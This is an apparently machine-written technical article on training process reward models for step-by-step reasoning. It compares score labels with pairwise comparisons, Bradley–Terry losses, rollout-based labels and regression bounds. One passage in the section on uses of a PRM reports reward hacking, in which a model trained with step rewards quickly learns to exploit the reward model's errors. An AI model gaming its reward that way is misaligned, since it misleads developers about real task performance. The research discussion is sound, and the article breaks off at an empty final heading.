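# Comparing Reasoning Steps Instead of Scoring Them, and Weighting Preference Pairs by Their Margin

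## Step-level reward models and the labels they learn from

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that takes a problem and a partial solution as input and scores the latest step. Large language models solve mathematics problems, write programs and operate websites by producing long chains of intermediate text, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Because a PRM scores every step, rather than only the finished answer as an outcome reward model does, its scores also show where a solution went wrong. Developers train PRMs on labeled steps. A label can either rate a single step or record which of two candidate steps is better.

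### Steps, prefixes and what the number means

A step is one unit of a model's reasoning, and where it ends is partly a matter of convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, cut solutions into roughly sixteen pieces, which did not have to be complete thoughts. For an agent that browses the web, a step is an action such as a click or a form entry.

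The prefix is the problem together with all the steps written before the one being judged. A PRM needs it because whether a step is correct can depend on what came before. For example, "so y = 4" is correct after 2y = 8 but not after 2y = 10. A PRM is a function $f(x, a)$ of a prefix $x$ and a step $a$. Its raw output can be any real number, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it to a probability.

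The probability that a step-level reward model assigns to a step has two meanings in the literature, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) points out. It can be the probability that the step is correct, or it can be the step value, which is the probability that a given model reaches a correct final answer from that step. The two can differ, since a true but pointless identity is a correct step that may have a low value, and a small arithmetic slip may have a high value if the model usually notices and corrects it. For agents, the step value is often the only practical choice because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes, nobody can say for certain whether a single action was correct until the outcome is known.

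### What people do with a PRM

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem, multiplied the PRM's probabilities for all the steps of each solution, and kept the solution with the highest product. With a PRM built on GPT-4, this solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote at every number of samples. The two reward models had learned from different data, which makes them harder to compare, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on identical data. Scoring each solution by its lowest step probability instead of the product gave a similar result, 77.6%.

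A PRM can also guide a search while the solution is still being written. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a typical procedure for writing software tests. The system extends several partial solutions by one step, scores them all, keeps the best three, and repeats. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that finds the lowest-scoring step of a finished solution, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest.

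The remaining use of a PRM is in training, where it can give a reward after each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers gives only one reward, at the end of a solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with step-level rewards in *Math-Shepherd*. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The model being trained will also learn to exploit the PRM's errors, a failure known as reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues found that this happened quickly with a PRM trained on human labels, so the quality of those labels matters more in training than when a PRM only ranks finished solutions.

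### Where score labels come from

A score label is an absolute judgment of one step. The best-known human score labels are in PRM800K, a dataset released by Lightman and colleagues. Labelers read step-by-step solutions to MATH problems and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer but had no reference solution. Under the instructions, a neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and easy to verify. A positive step meets those criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including a true one that makes too big a leap to check easily. In most of the data, labeling stopped at the first negative step. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

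Labelers can mark an ambiguous step neutral, which leaves the decision about how to treat it for later. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as positive when scoring solutions, and counting it as negative instead changed the result by less than a point. The scheme cannot record that one positive step is better than another. An early phase of the project, which produced about 5% of the data, came close to collecting that information because labelers saw several alternative next steps after the same prefix. But they still marked each alternative separately, and the team switched to whole solutions because the alternatives were often repetitive.

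Human marks are expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced them with sampling. Take a prefix and a step, have a language model finish the solution $k$ times, and check each final answer against the known one. Each of these completions is a rollout. If $c$ of the $k$ rollouts succeed, there are two common labels:

$$\hat{v}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{k}, \qquad \hat{v}_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

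The soft label estimates the step value directly. The hard label treats a step as acceptable if the right answer can still be reached from it. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and trained on hard labels, mainly because a yes-or-no target fits ordinary language-model training code. Their verifier performed about equally well with either label. Luo and colleagues also used eight rollouts, but preferred soft labels for their main results.

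*Athena* (2025) points out that hard labels depend on the number of rollouts, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that finishes the solutions. With $k$ rollouts, a step of true value $v$ gets the hard label 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^k$. For $v = 0.10$, that is 57% with eight rollouts and 97% with thirty-two, so more sampling makes a poor step look better. Soft labels do not shift systematically with the number of rollouts, though they are noisy with so few.

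Step labels can also come from language models prompted to act as judges and from formal verification tools. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared PRMs trained on human labels, a language model's judgments and rollouts, using ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution. Human labels did best with the least data, the language model's judgments came second, and rollouts came last with the most data. ProcessBench may favor human labels over rollouts, because it tests whether a step is correct, which is what human labelers mark, while rollouts estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer. A model can also do well on ProcessBench without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 85.2 out of 100 for a small model that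 learned only from whether 3,200 solutions ended correctly.

### Fitting scores and fitting comparisons

Suppose a step $a$ after prefix $x$ has the score label $y$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The usual pointwise loss, meaning one that fits each label on its own, is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{point}} = -\,y \log \sigma(f(x,a)) \;-\; (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(f(x,a))\bigr).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(f(x,a)) = y$, so a label of 0.60 pulls the predicted probability towards 0.60. For soft labels, some developers prefer the squared error $(\sigma(f(x,a)) - y)^2$, which has its minimum in the same place. *SCOPE* (2025) uses the squared error for its soft labels.

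A comparison label carries no number, only the judgment that one of two candidates is better. To learn from it, a developer needs a rule that turns two scores into the probability of a verdict. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that an item wins in proportion to its share of the two strengths. Writing the strength of a step as $e^{f(x,a)}$ gives

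$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x,A)}}{e^{f(x,A)} + e^{f(x,B)}} = \sigma\bigl(f(x,A) - f(x,B)\bigr).$$

The second form follows on dividing top and bottom by $e^{f(x,A)}$. Training then makes the observed verdicts as probable as possible. With $a^+$ for the preferred step and $a^-$ for the other, that means minimizing the pairwise loss

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(f(x,a^+) - f(x,a^-)\bigr).$$

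*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives this loss for whole responses, where it is the default way to train a reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for steps and partial solutions. The term in parentheses is the model gap, the difference between the PRM's current scores for the two candidates. At a gap of zero the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss shrinks towards zero as the preferred candidate's score rises above the other's, and grows almost linearly as it falls below.

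Now add a constant $c$ to the score of every candidate after prefix $x$. The model gap becomes

$$\bigl(f(x,a^+) + c\bigr) - \bigl(f(x,a^-) + c\bigr) = f(x,a^+) - f(x,a^-),$$

so the pairwise loss is exactly what it was. The constant can even be different for each prefix, as long as both candidates in every pair follow the same one. The pointwise loss has no such freedom. Take raw scores of 0.405 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both leaves the pairwise loss at 0.51 but moves the probabilities to 0.97 and 0.95. If the first step's label is 0.60, its pointwise loss doubles, from 0.67 to 1.39. Pairwise training on such data therefore teaches a PRM which continuation of a prefix is better, and nothing about whether any of them is good.

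### One prefix, three candidate steps

Suppose a prefix has three candidate next steps, A, B and C, with true step values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. These values can't be observed directly, so a developer sees only the results of eight rollouts from each candidate. In this example, the results are close to average, with 5, 4 and 1 successes.

| Candidate | True step value | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
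|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

The hard labels don't distinguish the three candidates, since all of them get a 1. The stricter cutoff in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation* helps somewhat. It labels the first step of a solution positive only if at least half of its rollouts succeed, so C drops to 0. A and B still get the same label, though, and one more failed rollout would have dropped B to 0 as well. Only the soft labels preserve both the order of the candidates and the rough distances between them.

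The same 24 rollouts also yield comparison labels. In each pair, the candidate with more successes is labeled as preferred, and the difference between the two soft labels is the label margin.

| Pair | Comparison label | Label margin | True difference | Softened label for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is better | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| B and C | B is better | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
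| A and C | A is better | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The last column follows a recipe from Luo and colleagues. Let $p$ and $q$ be the estimated values of two steps, with one rollout drawn from each. The first step wins outright if its rollout succeeds and the other fails, which has probability $p(1-q)$. Counting a draw as half a win brings the total to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$. The PRM is trained with this fraction as its target instead of a binary label for which step is better.

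Discarding the draws gives a different and rather tidy answer. The first step's share of the decided contests is then

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the log-odds of success as the score. So the model is a less arbitrary choice for steps than it may look, at least when the verdicts come from single rollouts. With the true values, A would win 60% of its decided contests against B and 93% against C.

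A plain comparison label leaves out all of this. The pairwise loss treats "A is better than B" and "A is better than C" equally, although the margin behind the second is four times as large. The first label is also much less reliable. Eight rollouts can measure a step's value only in increments of 0.125, which is more than the true difference between A and B, and another batch could easily return 4 successes for A and 5 for B. The result would be a flipped label, one that names the worse candidate as the better. A and B are a near-tie, a pair whose true difference is small compared with the noise in its label.

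A developer with these 24 rollouts must decide whether to train on the three numbers or the three verdicts, and how much weight to give a close pair like A and B relative to a clear one like A and C. The close pair might deserve less weight because its label is so often wrong, or at least as much because telling A from B is harder and a PRM is less likely to have learned it already.

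## When comparing gives a better measurement than scoring

Anyone who has scores for two steps can use them to rank the steps. If step A scored 0.625 and step B scored 0.500, then A is the better step, and nobody needs to collect a separate comparison. Knowing only that A beats B doesn't tell us either score. Comparisons therefore seem to carry strictly less information than scores, and a developer who can get scores seems to have no use for comparisons.

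Information theory supports this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a set of measurements can add information about the thing they measure. But the objection depends on two assumptions. The first is that comparisons come from sorting scores. A person or a language model can instead look at both candidates and pick one without scoring either, and if the judge makes fewer errors that way, the comparison is a better measurement. The second is that the reward model makes the best possible use of the scores, which a real one may not. Taking differences can then help, even though it adds no information, because errors that both candidates share cancel.

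### Comparing directly against sorting scores

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people compare by scoring. They gave seven tasks to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers for each task. Most tasks had a right answer, such as the fraction of a box that a circle fills, the distance between two cities or the pitch of a piano note. Others were matters of taste, such as how well a tagline suits a product. Each worker received one of two versions at random. One asked for a number for every item, and the other asked which item in each pair had the larger number. The researchers turned the numbers into orderings by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

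A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the same seven tasks with several figures revised. The table gives both versions, with direct comparisons before scores.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% vs 18% | 6% vs 17% | 98 s vs 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% vs 17% | 13% vs 17% | 31 s vs 70 s |
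| Distances between cities | 17% vs 46% | 17% vs 20% | 84 s vs 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% vs 46% | 40% vs 42% | 316 s vs 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% vs 31% | 20% vs 29% | 66 s vs 134 s |
| Product taglines | 29% vs 31% | 44% vs 42% | 251 s vs 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% vs 27% | 31% vs 35% | 105 s vs 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for them the "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed with one another.

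The most striking result in the 2014 figures is for distances between cities, where scoring gave 46% errors and comparing gave 17%. In the revised 2015 figures, that gap is 3 points. Comparing still gave fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, though by a wide margin only for circles and piano notes, and scoring did slightly better for taglines. Workers finished the comparison version faster in all seven tasks.

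People evidently compare two items directly rather than privately scoring each one, since otherwise the two error rates would be about equal. Someone looking at two circles side by side can see which one is bigger without knowing that it fills 40% of its box. Scoring also requires turning what they see into a number, and people do this differently. Some are generous, some are strict, and some change their standards over an afternoon.

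None of this applies to comparison labels that a developer computes from rollouts. In the earlier example, A beat B because 5 successes are more than 4. No judge compared the two steps directly, so the data-processing inequality applies, and the label can't be more reliable than the two success counts it was computed from.

### How accurate a comparison has to be

Fewer errors are not enough for comparing to win, because a comparison yields at most one bit while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a simple model. Suppose each of $d$ items has a true quality $w_j$. A score is $w_j$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. A comparison of items $j$ and $k$ returns only the sign of $w_j - w_k$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$. (This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry with a bell curve in place of the logistic function.)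 A judge makes $n$ measurements, spread evenly over the items or the pairs. For large $n$, the smallest average squared error per item that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

$$\text{scoring: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{comparing: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a number below 1/4 that shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise.

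Every bound contains the factor $d/n$, so the choice between scoring and comparing depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or the measurement budget. Comparing is better if its noise is low enough, but the constants are far too loose to determine how low that is. Since $\kappa$ is below 1/4, the bounds guarantee that comparing is better only if the standard deviation of its noise is less than about a ninth of that for scoring, and that scoring is better only if the standard deviation for comparing is more than seventy times that for scoring. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary open in 2015. Lee and Courtade later raised the lower bounds for comparing in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, which narrows the gap from one side.

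A rough calculation for a single pair is more useful. Let $t = (w_j - w_k)/\sigma_o$ be the true gap in units of the comparison noise, and imagine a judge who could report the noisy gap itself. Reporting only its sign keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\varphi(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr)}$$

of the statistical information about the gap, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. That is 64% for two equal items, 13% at $t = 2$ and 1.5% at $t = 3$.

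If a judge scored both items but reported only the winner, the comparison's noise variance $\sigma_o^2$ would be twice the noise variance of a single score, $\sigma_c^2$, and at least 36% of the information in the two scores would be lost. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. For a nearly equal pair, a direct comparison is more informative than a pair of scores when $\sigma_o^2$ is below $4\sigma_c^2/\pi$, or about $1.27\,\sigma_c^2$. For a lopsided pair, the comparison has to be much more accurate, because the winner is obvious and the verdict reveals little about the size of the win.

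Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time for three of the tasks and checked the resulting estimates against the truth. On spelling, where the raw error rates were closest in the revised figures, scores gave slightly more accurate values, with a mean squared error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. On piano notes, comparisons were more accurate, with an error of 0.444 against 0.508 for scores. Comparisons ranked the items better on both tasks. Their rank correlation with the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling and 0.51 against 0.30 for notes. This is encouraging for a PRM used only to choose among continuations of one prefix, since that requires only a ranking.

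It is safer to leave distances out, although their pooled result favors comparing even more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.09 for scoring. A correlation of 0.09 means that the scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. This matches the original error rate of 46% but not the revised 20%, yet both papers print the same pooled figures.

The practical advice from this work is to collect a few comparisons and a few scores on items with known answers, measure the noise in each, and then choose between them before paying for a large dataset.

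### Ratings and comparisons of text

Translations and lines of algebra are harder to compare than circles because they can be good in one respect and bad in another. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) studied whole translations of German sentences into English. Sixteen raters scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen raters chose the better translation in 400 pairs made from the same material. Raters judged a quarter of the items twice, so their consistency with themselves could also be checked. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

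| | Ratings | Standardized ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |

Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing, although with so few raters the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Comparing barely improved agreement between raters. Agreement was highest for standardized ratings, for which the researchers subtracted each rater's average and divided by the rater's standard deviation. Standardizing removes much of the difference between strict and generous raters, and avoiding that difference is supposed to be a main advantage of comparing.

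The raters found comparing slightly easier than scoring, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. Their main complaint was about pairs that were similar, or similarly bad. They could answer that they had no preference, but could not record whether both translations were good or both were poor. They complained even though Kreutzer and colleagues had picked pairs with large differences in automatically measured quality, which should have made comparing easy. Ratings also miss some preferences, because annotators can prefer one of two responses that they rate the same.

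Reward models trained on the ratings also did better. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 with translation quality, against 0.13 for models trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Quality here means how few edits a translation needs to match a reference translation. Using the reward models to train a translation system raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

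Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the training with simulated labels, computed from the reference translations and therefore free of human noise. The correlations were then 0.26 for scores and still 0.13 for comparisons. Since cleaner labels didn't improve the comparison-trained model, the problem was in the training, not in unreliable comparers. The researchers suspect overfitting, since 400 pairs are very few.

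For single steps, the closest evidence comes from language models acting as judges. Tree-of-thoughts is a step-by-step search like the one described earlier, except that the language model rates the candidate steps instead of a PRM. In *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) replaced the ratings with a knockout tournament and kept the rest of the search the same. The model, GPT-3.5, received two candidates at a time and picked the more promising one, until only a few were left. The researchers also tried a version that kept the ratings but asked for each one several times and took the majority answer.

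| Share of problems solved | One rating per step | Comparisons | Repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (254 algebra questions) | 57.1% | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| Game of 24 (100 arithmetic puzzles) | 34.3% | 36.3% | 40.0% |
| Sudoku, 3×3 (10 puzzles) | 86.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Sudoku, 4×4 (10 puzzles) | 46.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Sudoku, 5×5 (10 puzzles) | 46.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Comparing never did worse than a single rating, but the gains are small. A difference of two points is about five AQuA questions or two Game of 24 puzzles, averaged over three runs. Repeated rating beat comparing on Game of 24 and on the 4×4 Sudokus, but it generated much more text. On Game of 24, comparing generated about as much text as rating once. Comparing therefore seems to reduce a judge's noise without much extra text, though extra ratings can sometimes match it.

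Zhang and colleagues report higher figures for their complete method, 63.0% on AQuA and 41.0% on Game of 24. But that method also lets the search return to steps it had passed over, which helped by itself, so comparing accounts for only part of the gain. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, and a judge that rarely misrates a step has less to gain from switching to comparisons.

### Errors that both candidates share

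Now suppose that the scores are already in hand, so that no change of question can make the judge more accurate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask whether it can still pay to train on differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. They assume that the score of step $a$ after prefix $x$ has the form

$$r(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b(x) + \text{noise}.$$

The reward model can learn $f^*$. The term $b(x)$ is the same for every step after a given prefix, and it can be any function of the prefix, including one the reward model cannot represent. It might reflect how hard the problem is or how strict that batch's annotator was.

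With $r_j$ for the score of step $a_j$, the two methods minimize the average of these squared errors:

$$\text{value regression: } \bigl(f(x,a_j) - r_j\bigr)^2$$

$$\text{difference regression: } \Bigl(\bigl[f(x,a_j) - f(x,a_k)\bigr] - \bigl[r_j - r_k\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

In $r_j - r_k$, the term $b(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and vanishes. Value regression has to cope with it.

Pairs are not essential to this trick. Let $e_j = f(x,a_j) - r_j$ be the error on one of $m$ steps after the same prefix, and $\bar e$ the average of those errors. Then

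$$\sum_{j<k} (e_j - e_k)^2 = m \sum_{j} (e_j - \bar e)^2,$$

so difference regression over all pairs is ordinary regression after subtracting the average error for each prefix. It does for prefixes roughly what standardizing did for the translation raters.

A small example shows how badly value regression can go wrong. The numbers come from a proof by Lee and colleagues, and the story about problems and steps is added here for illustration. There are two problems, one easy and one hard. After every prefix, a model can take a careful step or a quick one, and the careful step's value is always 0.125 higher. Both kinds of step have a value 0.75 lower on the hard problem than on the easy one. The model that produced the data mostly took quick steps on the easy problem and careful steps on the hard one.

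| Problem | Step | Value | Times sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Careful | 0.875 | 1 |
| Easy | Quick | 0.750 | 3 |
| Hard | Careful | 0.125 | 3 |
| Hard | Quick | 0.000 | 1 |

Suppose the reward model can tell careful steps from quick ones but can't tell hard problems from easy ones. Value regression then gives each kind of step its average value:

$$\text{careful: } \frac{0.875 + 3 \times 0.125}{4} = 0.3125, \qquad \text{quick: } \frac{3 \times 0.750 + 0}{4} = 0.5625.$$

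The reward model scores quick steps higher than careful ones, which is wrong on both problems. Careful steps score lower only because they appear on hard problems. The difference between the careful step and the quick step is 0.875 − 0.750 = 0.125 on the easy problem and 0.125 − 0 = 0.125 on the hard one, so difference regression learns that the careful step is better by 0.125.

More data doesn't correct value regression's error. In the proof, the reward model must be one of two functions, the misleading averages above or one with the correct gap of 0.125. With 100 prefixes, value regression selects the misleading one with probability above 99.98%, however many steps it has for each prefix. Difference regression selects the correct one with probability above 99% after ten prefixes, as long as each has at least two sampled steps.

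Comparing steps can give a better measurement than scoring them without violating the data-processing inequality. The scores contain all the information in their differences, and a reward model that could represent a problem's difficulty would learn the right ranking from either. But if the model can't represent difficulty, the effect of difficulty ends up in its scores for the steps.

It isn't clear how closely PRMs resemble this case. A PRM reads the problem and can learn something about how hard it is. Difficulty also seldom lowers every step value by the same amount. Values can't fall below zero, so a very hard problem squeezes them together, and subtraction doesn't restore the gap between two steps. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their assumption holds for language models. They prove that without it, every learning method, whether it uses scores or differences, has a worst case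 in which the loss grows with the part of the reward that the model can't represent.

### Why neither method wins everywhere

Lee and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error in a reward model's predictions after subtracting the average for each prefix, since only the differences that remain affect which step comes out on top. Let the data contain $N_x$ prefixes with $N_a$ steps each, so $N = N_x N_a$ labels in all. If the reward model comes from a finite set of candidate functions, the bounds are, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor,

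$$\text{value regression: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{difference regression: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{FR + \sigma^2}{N}.$$

$F$ is the largest absolute score that any candidate function gives, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The term $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the best candidate function, including any part of $b(x)$ that function can't represent.

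Difference regression removes $\varepsilon$, the only term that more data can't shrink. It also divides $FR$ by the number of labels instead of the number of prefixes. With 1,000 prefixes and eight steps each, that makes the term eight times smaller. The reduction is largest when rewards vary widely from problem to problem but only a little from step to step, because $R$ is then much larger than $F$.

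On these bounds differences look at least as good in every respect, but that changes for linear models, which score a step with a weighted sum of $d$ features. A developer gets a model of this kind by training only the last layer of a language model. Without any shared error, the bounds become

$$\text{value regression: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2\, d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{difference regression: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2\, d_C}{N^2}.$$

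A shared error adds further terms to value regression but not to difference regression. Among steps after the same prefix, the features vary in $d_C$ directions, where $d_C$ is at most $d$. The constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_C$ measure how unevenly the data cover the features and the feature differences, respectively, and either can be far larger than the other.

In a one-feature example from the paper, an ordinary step has the feature value 1 and a rare step has the value 2, so a model with weight $\theta$ predicts scores of $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Value regression can estimate $\theta$ precisely from a thousand scores of ordinary steps, and $\theta$ is also the predicted gap between the two kinds. Difference regression can't learn $\theta$ from a pair of ordinary steps, because their predicted difference is zero for any $\theta$. It can learn only from pairs that contain one step of each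 kind, which make up about 2% of all pairs if 1% of the sampled steps are rare.

Value regression gets this advantage by assuming the model is correct. If a rare step is not really worth twice as much as an ordinary one, even a precise estimate of $\theta$ gives the wrong gap. Value regression has a different problem when a feature describes the prefix and only a few prefixes have it. It must estimate the feature's weight from little data, while taking differences cancels the feature.

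### Tests on synthetic data and on real responses

In a synthetic test, Lee and colleagues varied the shared error and the supply of informative pairs separately. Each dataset had 200 contexts, which play the role of prefixes, and eight sampled actions per context. An action's true value depended on one of its features, which could be positive or negative. In each context one sign was more common, and the other appeared with probability $\delta$. The parameter $\beta$ set the typical size of the shared error $b(x)$, relative to a typical size of 1 for the learnable part.

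The table shows how much higher regret was with value regression than with difference regression. Regret is the reward lost by taking the action with the highest predicted score instead of the best action, so a positive number means difference regression did better.

| Probability of the rarer sign | No shared error ($\beta = 0$) | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0$ | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
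| $\delta = 0.02$ | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| $\delta = 0.20$ | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| $\delta = 0.50$ | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

Without a shared error, value regression did better at every $\delta$, but only slightly as long as the rarer sign appeared at all. A large shared error hurt it by much more than it had gained without one. In this setting at least, differences are the safer choice when some informative pairs exist. In the top row, however, actions in the same context never differed in the feature that mattered, so differences carried no information about it, and even badly biased scores gave better decisions.

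A developer who knows neither $\beta$ nor $\delta$ can train on a mixture of the two losses and choose the proportions by checking predicted differences on held-out contexts. In the synthetic test, this performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods for every $\delta$ above zero. It failed at $\delta = 0$, where the held-out differences were as uninformative as the training ones.

The response-selection test used real text, but the candidates were whole responses, not steps. Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to generate 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including GSM8K and MATH. Three existing reward models scored the responses. The researchers trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, with Llama's internal representation of a response as input. For each of the other 200 prompts, a scorer picked one of the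 1,000 responses. Both methods used the same scores for the same responses, so any advantage for comparing could not come from a more accurate judge.

With 64 or more labeled responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage. That threshold is demanding for step-level data, because labeling 64 candidate steps with eight rollouts each would take 512 completions for a single prefix. The test also kept the language model frozen. A PRM that trains all its layers might learn to account for difficult prompts, so that training on differences would help less.

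The theory covers squared differences between numerical scores, not the Bradley–Terry loss. Lee and colleagues leave an analysis of that loss to future work, though they did try binary preferences in a separate test of mathematical search. A shared error $b(x)$ still can't flip a binary preference, because adding it to both scores doesn't change which is larger. But a binary preference discards the size of the difference, which difference regression keeps, and the bounds don't show how many extra pairs a PRM would need to compensate.

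## Which steps can be compared, and what comparisons leave unknown

So far, both steps in a comparison have followed the same prefix. A developer with a tree of partial solutions can also compare steps that follow different prefixes, which measures something different. The choice of pairs affects how a PRM can be used, because same-prefix comparisons leave out information that many searches and every cutoff require.

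### Three kinds of pair

In the earlier example, steps A, B and C have values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. We can take their shared prefix to be a problem and one first step, P. R, another first step for the same problem, has three continuations of its own, D, E and F. If the model generates each continuation equally often, the value of a first step is the average value of its continuations.

| First step | Its value | Second step | Its value | Change |
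|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | A | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| P | 0.40 | B | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| P | 0.40 | C | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| R | 0.20 | D | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| R | 0.20 | E | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| R | 0.20 | F | 0.10 | −0.10 |

A same-prefix pair, such as A and B, holds everything before the step constant. The result shows which continuation is better from that point.

A cross-branch pair consists of two steps at the same depth that follow different prefixes, such as B and D. Comparing their values shows which partial solution, prefix included, is more likely to succeed. B has the higher value, 0.50 to D's 0.35. But D raised the value of its branch by 0.15, while B raised its own by only 0.10, so D is arguably the better step in the worse branch. Anyone who collects human labels on such pairs has to tell the labelers whether to judge the step alone or the whole partial solution.

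A within-solution pair consists of an earlier step and a later step from the same solution, such as P and A. The later step's prefix contains the earlier step, so the difference in their values is the progress between them. After P, step A raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60, while step C lowers it to 0.10. For neighboring steps, reinforcement-learning researchers call this change the advantage, which measures how much better the later step is than the model's average choice at that point.

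### One search tree, two datasets

*O1-CODER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1 reasoning model for programming, shows how one search tree can supply either score labels or comparisons. A language model plans a program in pseudocode, refines the plan step by step, and writes the code. Each finished program earns a reward that combines whether it compiles with the share of tests it passes. The search passes this reward back to every step on the path to that program, so every step in the tree ends up with a value.

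The point-wise format stores each step with its prefix and value, and the PRM learns from these records with the cross-entropy loss. The pair-wise format stores a prefix with two continuations and marks the one with the higher value as the winner, and the PRM learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

For the small tree above, the point-wise format gives eight records. The pair-wise format gives seven pairs: P with R, three pairs among A, B and C, and three among D, E and F. Eight steps can form 28 pairs, so the pair-wise format leaves out 21, including nine cross-branch pairs at the second step and six within-solution pairs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe both formats but don't test which trains the better PRM.

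### The missing level

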